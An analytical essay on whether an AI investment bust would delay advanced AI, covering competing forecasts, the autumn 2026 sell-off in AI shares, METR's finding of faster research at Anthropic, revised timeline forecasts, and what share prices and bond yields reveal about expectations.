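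More recent forecasts have been too low again. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that forecasters had been about right on benchmarks but had underestimated growth in AI revenue. Investors watch revenue when deciding whether to keep funding AI, so an error there matters more for forecasting a crash than an error on a benchmark.

A forecast that allows for a bust looks too pessimistic until the bust comes, so the errors don't show that warnings of a crash are always wrong. But they suggest that estimates of future AI spending should have very wide ranges, wider than those either group gave in 2022.

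### The case for a large effect

A reader who replied to Benjamin Todd's essay on AI stocks thought a bust would slow AI far more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet. The reader argued that AI progress depends on rapid growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field. A bust would interrupt both. By contrast, the reader thought an investment bust in 2017 would probably not have done much harm to iPhone technology, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it.

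Todd agreed, provided that investment in compute falls significantly and stays down. AI capabilities would then advance much more slowly, but only while investment stayed low. That condition might not hold because, as he also noted, share prices can crash without investment falling, and further advances might attract new money before a cut takes effect.

That last possibility depends on whether companies train better models during the delay, using chips they have already ordered, and whether customers pay for those models. If both happen, investors have a reason to return before the shortage begins, but if the models disappoint, nobody will be willing to end the shortage when it comes. Todd's argument is therefore stronger for a crash caused by panic than for one caused by weak products.

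The International AI Safety Report warns that scaling could slow substantially if revenue disappoints. That scenario is also closer to the lasting fall Todd describes than to a bad month for share prices.

### The case for a modest effect

A LessWrong commenter makes the most detailed argument that AI could get through a bust with only a moderate loss. The commenter thought a burst bubble might leave the compute behind 2031's models up to three times below a projected 200- to 400-fold increase. That increase equals 7.6 to 8.6 doublings, and a threefold cut would remove 1.6 of them, leaving about four fifths of the expected doublings.

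The estimate assumes at least one strong company survives. To stay on the lower path, that company would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity for training by 2030, and as much again for serving customers. The commenter thought annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion could pay for this. Google could afford it from its existing business, and could also hire researchers from failed rivals and take over their nearly finished data-centre sites. Alphabet's current capital expenditure is already well above the sums involved.

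In the same forecast, compute growth slows sharply around 2029 to 2031 even without a bust, because spending reaches the most that anyone will pay before AGI exists. A bust therefore appears to matter less, since it removes much less growth than it would in a forecast where compute grew fast throughout the 2030s.

Another commenter on the same page described how a slowdown could repair the labs' finances. A lab has to earn back what it spent on training a model before a better one makes that model obsolete. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the model brings in $200 million a month after running costs. The lab loses $200 million if a rival overtakes the model after four months, but makes $600 million if progress slows and the model stays competitive for eight. The next model would probably also cost less than it would have in a race, so the lab might be able to pay for it without new investors.

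This would help labs survive, but it depends on slower progress and assumes that customers keep paying the same prices. In a crash caused by weak demand, revenue might fall before labs could make up the loss by selling each model for longer.

In autumn 2025, Mowshowitz expected a financial crisis to have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. One reader doubted this because the labs depended on enormous sums for data centres and for the skilled people who write training data. After a crash, the reader argued, investors might refuse even projects that made economic sense, because funding AI would no longer look responsible. Another reader answered that the US or Chinese government could pay instead.

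Grants and junior posts were scarce for a long time after the expert-systems bust, which gives some support to the first reader's view. But AI had few customers then, and today's labs have large revenues. A government rescue is harder to judge because its size and speed would depend on politics. It would also have to come early to prevent a shortage, since a public programme would wait as long for power and chip factories as a private one.

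The reader who suggested government funding also predicted that the bubble would burst once METR's time horizon had clearly returned to its old pace of doubling every seven months. That hadn't happened by October 2026, yet AI shares fell sharply at the end of that month. Share prices can evidently fall without the slowdown in capability growth that would justify much later timelines.

### Different crashes and different facts

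| Forecast | Crash it describes | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Compute investment falls significantly and stays down | AI slows a lot while the fall lasts |
| International AI Safety Report | Revenue disappoints and companies cut investment | Scaling slows substantially, and progress depends more on algorithms |
| LessWrong commenter | A bubble bursts before 2031, and at least one strong company survives | Up to three times less compute for the models of about 2031 |
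| Mowshowitz | A financial crisis | At most a modest effect on the arrival of dangerous superintelligence |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the middle column, where the forecasts make different assumptions about how long funding stays scarce and who still has money. The two forecasts don't contradict each other. Todd could accept the LessWrong estimate for a short bust, and the commenter could accept that a lasting collapse at every large company would slow AI a lot.

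Even if everyone described the same crash, some disagreements would remain, including whether a few rich companies can sustain progress at the frontier. The commenter's argument that they can depends on Google, and it would be considerably weaker if Google's investors demanded cuts. Todd's concern about debt-funded building is another reason to doubt it.

Another question is how much AI research depends on compute. If AI systems can soon speed up research without more chips, even a lasting fall in investment may come too late to matter much. If experiments remain the bottleneck, a threefold loss of compute also slows the search for better algorithms, and the commenter's comparison of doublings understates the harm.

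Forecasters also disagree about whether a bust would be evidence that AGI is further away. The LessWrong essay that prompted the commenter's estimate argued that if language models were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble, so a bubble would mean AGI is further away. Any crash would then be a strong reason to lengthen timelines. But the essay also allowed that AI could transform the economy without making its developers a profit. Open models are only months behind the best ones, and any company can run them on rented chips, which limits what the leading labs can charge. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and investors could lose their money even though the technology worked. Such a crash would reduce funding but would be weak evidence of how close AGI is.

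Finally, whether a delay is "modest" depends on when one expects AGI. At the rate OpenAI's compute spending has been growing, a threefold reduction would set the company back about a year. That delay would hardly change a forecast of AGI in the 2040s, but it would come close to doubling the time remaining in a forecast of 2028.

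## The 2026 sell-off and what happened to forecasts

The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, reached a record in early October 2026 and was 20% below it by late November. In the same weeks, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier, some by years, although anyone using share prices as a guide to AI progress would have moved them later.

### From the October record to early December

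The decline began gradually. The Nasdaq Composite, which is broader than the Nasdaq 100, lost just over 5% in October, as John (2026) reported in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. On 2 November the Nasdaq 100 closed more than 10% below its peak, its third correction of the year according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that investors had long assumed all money spent on AI was well spent, and were now questioning that assumption. Third-quarter results had just shown that AI spending pushed several hyperscalers' cash flow below zero.

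The US midterm elections followed on 3 November. The Dow Jones index rose 3% the next day, but on 5 November it fell 3.4% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributed the fall to voters' support for candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres. But investors already knew most of the results when they bought shares on 4 November, so the election is at best a partial explanation. One new development by the 5th was a statement by Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, who told a conference that building data centres in the United States was going to be harder.

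The worst week ended on 20 November. The Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4%, its largest weekly fall since March 2020, and an index of chip companies lost 17.1%, its largest since 2001, according to *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026). By then the fall had spread well beyond technology. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported that the S&P 500, which covers most large US companies, had fallen for seven days in a row.

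Nvidia also had a leadership crisis, in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and soon returned. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, President Trump intervened to reinstate him after the market had dropped. Nvidia's shares rose 31% on Monday 23 November, but two days later the Nasdaq 100 fell as much as 4.7% during the day, which again put it 20% below its record. By then the companies in the index had lost more than $8.5 trillion of market value, according to Bloomberg figures in the Chinese report *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (凤凰网, 2026).

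During the sell-off, Anthropic went public at $83 a share. Investors had hoped the listing would draw new buyers into AI shares. The price jumped on the first day but fell below $83 on 24 November.

Shares recovered again at the end of that week. The S&P 500 had its largest weekly gain in more than a year, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

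On 4 December AI shares fell sharply again. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited media reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

| Nasdaq Composite, close | Level | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
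| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.0% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% |

Despite all the movement in between, the index ended this period only 0.5% below where it had closed on 5 November.

Shares in the companies that sell AI hardware fell much more than shares in the companies that buy it. On 5 November Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2% and 4%, according to Stanciuc. From the October peak to 25 November, six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the fall in the Nasdaq 100, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. The buyers' losses matter more for forecasts because the buyers' access to money determines how many chips they can order, and a low Nvidia share price does not stop Microsoft from paying for a data centre.

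### Spending plans after the falls

Many fund managers expected lower share prices to lead to lower spending. In Bank of America's monthly survey for November, which covered 169 managers with $461 billion in assets, a record 38% thought that companies were investing too much, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months. The managers had also become much less keen on technology stocks. In October, the percentage who held more of these stocks than their benchmark exceeded the percentage who held less by 37 points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the largest monthly drop since 2006.

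The 52% is the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one, and a cut at a single company would prove them right. If Meta reduced its planned spending of up to $145 billion by a tenth, the total for the five largest spenders would fall by less than 2%. Overinvestment means only that shareholders will not earn enough from the spending, which could still produce better AI.

These managers were also not preparing for a general crisis. Only 3% predicted a recession, and they held less cash than at any time in the previous three months. However, 樊 notes that they answered between 6 and 12 November, which was before the worst week of the sell-off.

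No cut of the kind they expected had been reported by early December. In late October, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had signalled that they would keep spending heavily. On 25 November 凤凰网 still described lower spending as a possibility, and Xinhua's account of the falls on 4 December mentions no cut at any hyperscaler. Planned capex for 2026 had reached $828 billion despite the year's two earlier corrections. But the hyperscalers usually announce their plans for a new year with their results in late January or early February, so any decision they made in response to November's falls might not be public yet.

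Analysts lowered their expectations sooner. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, wrote on 5 November that capex growth would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never be built, and that up to 20% would face longer approvals. He still expected capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

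If Ives's low-end estimate of $1 trillion covers the same companies as the $828 billion for 2026, spending would grow by only about 21% in 2027, compared with the recent rate of 70%. As a rough calculation, using the assumptions of the earlier table on flat spending, a stock of 100 units of compute would then reach 186 after a year instead of 221. That is less than three months behind the old trend. The shortfall would become serious only if growth stayed at that rate for several years.

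Powell McCormick said that every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States. A company that moves a data centre abroad delays some of its compute but still spends the money.

### Forecasts that moved earlier

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, the day the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main reason. This conclusion led several forecasters to revise their timelines within two weeks.

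The AI Futures Project published the most detailed revision on 10 November, after others in April and August. It concerns the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone well beyond the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on its AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say it will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

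They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. One way to reach this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling, measured in logarithms, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Kokotajlo's simulations from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The team then tried several ways of projecting the new evidence forward:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
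|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the recent increase in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
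| Extend, exponentially, the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. METR's range for the change in speed, from 1.3-fold to threefold, also allows a much less dramatic result. The earliest date is the least secure. It comes from a small and unusual group of simulations, because such a fast speed-up was very unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. They tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

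Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her reason is that the acceleration can compound, because each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next. She calculates that extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. She presents this as a naive projection, so it should not be read as her forecast.

Cotra also points to a statement in Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Investors therefore had access to some of the main evidence for shorter timelines when Anthropic's shares fell below $83. Some may not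 have read or believed the statement, while others may have thought that faster research would not make the shares worth more.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He gave this estimate, one of the highest, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November. He expects superintelligence to come from a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI.

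The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had shortened his own forecast a few days earlier. At the start of the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. It went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI is still weak at inventing new theories, which matter a great deal in mathematics. Patel argues that they matter less in AI research, because a company only needs a method that makes training more efficient, and persistent testing can find one without a new theory. The transformer combined existing ideas, and he reports one researcher's view that somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

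His comparison leaves out the cost of testing. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but a company may need a large training run to test whether a new method works on a large model. In Epoch AI's test of autonomous inventors, neither model matched the human method, which is a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over so directly.

Other forecasts moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also warns against treating 2027 as the baseline, because small changes in an accelerating trend can shift its end date a lot.

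The researcher Ege Erdil is even more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

### The funding behind the forecasts

Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down substantially. A crash would not be deliberate, so the condition does not exclude one. Funding affects the forecast indirectly. The AI Futures Model takes projected compute and staff as inputs, and the straight-line methods extrapolate from a period in which Anthropic could pay for more of both. If Anthropic could no longer do so, the trends would presumably slow.

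How much a sell-off affects a forecast depends on the forecast's date. If every AI company had stopped ordering chips on 20 November 2026, and existing orders covered six months, new chips would have kept arriving until about May 2027. The February 2027 forecast would not change, and a forecast of July 2027 would hardly change. Anyone forecasting mid-2028 would have to allow for a year without new chips. Erdil's median is late enough for several busts and recoveries to happen first.

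The acceleration is itself expensive. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most heavily each went from using around $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use $1.75 million worth of agents annually. A company that lost its funding would have to ration coding agents as well as experiments.

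### What share prices can show about AI progress

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on more than how capable AI becomes. A standard formula for the value of a share that pays a steadily growing dividend is:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − dividend growth)

The discount rate is the annual return investors require. If the dividend is $5, investors require 8% and they expect growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. Suppose they become more confident that AI will transform the economy, and the return they require rises to 10%. If this company's expected growth stays at 3%, the share falls to about $71. It would return to $100 only if expected growth also rose by two percentage points.

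Good news about AI can therefore lower share prices, including those of AI companies if competition keeps their profits down. Bad news can also raise some prices, as when investors reward hyperscalers for spending less. Investors who thought advanced AI might lead to human extinction, or to governments taking over the leading companies, would pay less for the shares because they expected the technology to work.

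Hardware stocks fell hardest in November. That would be consistent with investors expecting companies to buy fewer chips, but they could have expected this because of voters, high interest rates or weak AI products. OpenAI's flat revenue is the clearest news about AI itself. Xinhua links it to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Disappointed customers are evidence about demand, but the flat revenue covers only two months at one company. Kokotajlo's December 2025 test, whether AI revenue would quadruple or merely double in 2026, covers the whole industry over a full year.

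Research can also advance quickly while revenue grows slowly. A company may use its best AI for its own research before selling it, and a model that proves theorems is not necessarily better at the office work that most customers pay for. Mowshowitz writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, while AI shares were collapsing. A proof like that earns almost nothing directly, so investors had no reason to value it at billions of dollars.

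### Interest rates as a measure of expectations

Some economists think bonds are a better guide than shares. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which first circulated in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less, whether they expect it to go well or badly. If AI will soon make everyone rich, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later than it is now, and if it will soon kill everyone, they will never spend their savings. In both cases people want to spend more today, so borrowers have to offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate to persuade them to lend.

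A bond that pays $100 after inflation in ten years can illustrate this. Suppose that people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, that their consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and that doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar. The last assumption makes the bond worth:

price = $100 ÷ 1.01^10 × average of (consumption today ÷ consumption in ten years)

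With normal growth, consumption in ten years is 1.22 times today's level, and the price is $74. A buyer who pays $74 now and receives $100 in ten years earns 3.0% a year. The other rows add a 20% chance of something drastic:

| What people expect in ten years | Price of the bond today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | $74 | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that consumption is ten times today's | $61 | 5.0% |
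| 20% chance of human extinction | $59 | 5.3% |
| 20% chance that savers' consumption is half of today's | $96 | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, a moderate chance of utopia raises the real yield by about two percentage points, and a moderate chance of extinction raises it by nearly as much. Chow and his co-authors based their argument on this effect. Long-term real interest rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, which meant that either the market or the forecasts of short timelines were wrong.

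The last row shows why some people disagree. Automation could make the economy much richer and still leave many workers without wages. Workers who fear this have a strong reason to save now, and if enough people shared that fear, expecting transformative AI would lower interest rates. The direction of the effect depends on how people expect the gains to be divided. Owners of capital might also save more if they expected wealth to give them unusual influence after the transition.

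Another reply is that bond investors may not have thought much about AI. Chow and his co-authors accept this possibility, and point out that anyone who disagrees with the market can try to profit by borrowing long-term at today's rates. But few people can borrow large sums for thirty years, and a trader who bets on higher rates can run out of money before other investors change their minds. A low interest rate is therefore weaker evidence against short timelines than it would be if such bets were easy.

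The relation is also hard to find in the data. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell on average after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If the theory is right, the releases made investors think that transformative AI was less likely or would bring less growth. The fall could mean the opposite if the last row of the table is closer to the truth.

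### Yields near 5% in autumn 2026

The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years in early December 2026. The theory predicts high rates when investors expect transformative AI, but normal growth and inflation could also explain a yield near 5%. The 5% is a nominal rate, not adjusted for inflation. If investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real yield was about 2.5%, and in the example above normal growth alone produces 3%.

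Changes in the yield are more useful than its level because forecasters changed their minds so much in November. The ten-year yield closed at 4.84% on 5 November and 5.02% on 4 December. If expected inflation stayed the same and AI caused the whole 0.18-point rise, then in the worked example investors raised their probability of extremely rapid growth within ten years from zero to about 2%. The AI Futures Project had just moved a major milestone from about 2029 to 2027. Bond investors as a group evidently did not change their views in a similar way, unless something else was also pushing yields down.

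Most of the other influences pushed yields up. The Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates, and on 4 December traders put the chance of an increase the following week at about 95%. On 25 November, when the Nasdaq 100 returned to 20% below its record, 中财网's *AI交易突然崩盘 纳斯达克100重挫20%进入熊市* (2026) attributed the fall to news about tariffs and higher inflation than investors had expected. Higher inflation raises nominal yields and makes a Fed increase more likely, regardless of what happens in AI. The AI boom also raises interest rates because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers, even if those companies are all wrong about AI.

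Yields and AI shares fell together on two of the worst days. The ten-year yield dropped from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December. Under the theory, yields and AI shares would fall together if investors decided that transformative AI was further away. They also fall together when frightened investors sell shares and buy government bonds. On 4 December, yields also fell because a report that morning showed that US employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs in November, and traders responded by expecting two interest-rate increases in 2027 instead of three. This improved the outlook for interest rates, so rates cannot explain why AI shares fell that day.

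Nvidia's troubles explain part of it. The company's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, a day after senators questioned Huang about chips that may have been diverted illegally, and after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. Huang's earlier departure had worried investors because nobody knew how a new chief executive would handle Nvidia's stakes in its customers and its guarantees for them. That concern did bear on the supply of compute, since specialist cloud companies might be unable to finance new data centres without Nvidia's support. But the 31% jump on 23 November followed a change of personnel, not an improvement in Nvidia's chips or in AI models.

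Opposition to data centres is different because it can delay compute directly. A forecaster who has already counted that delay should not add a second delay for the fall in share prices.

Each of these explanations accounts for some of the falls, though the available figures are not enough to determine reliably how much. The explanations leave little reason to think that investors had learned something about AI research that forecasters had missed. Investors had better information about revenue and borrowing costs, but METR's team had seen internal data on the speed of research that shareholders had not.

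### Falling prices without a lasting loss of money

In *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, posted on LessWrong on 21 November, Pretentious Penguin (2026) asked whether investors might refuse for now to pay for the compute even if continued investment would produce superintelligence in one to five years. The two are compatible, since investors could expect somebody else to collect the profits.

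A financial correction is less likely to delay the milestone if the milestone is close. If Christiano's one-in-three possibility comes true, investors refusing to fund companies in November 2026 would be too late to prevent it. If the milestone is five years away, companies would need several more rounds of funding, and investors could refuse any of them.

Nobody has yet seen what happens to research when several leading developers spend two or three years unable to find the money for the chips they want. The autumn of 2026 did not test this. Anthropic completed its flotation and keeps the money it raised, even though its shares later fell below the offer price. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible flotation in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Trump's intervention at Nvidia cost no public money, so it is weak evidence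 that the US government would pay to keep an AI company running.

The episode shows that forecast AI timelines can become much shorter during a severe fall in AI shares. The forecasters had new evidence about research, and they gave it far more weight than they gave the market. But METR's report came out on the same day as the largest one-day fall of early November, so there is no way to observe how they would have responded to the fall alone. The fall alone might have led some of them to move their dates later, and their new dates might have been even earlier if investors had remained enthusiastic.
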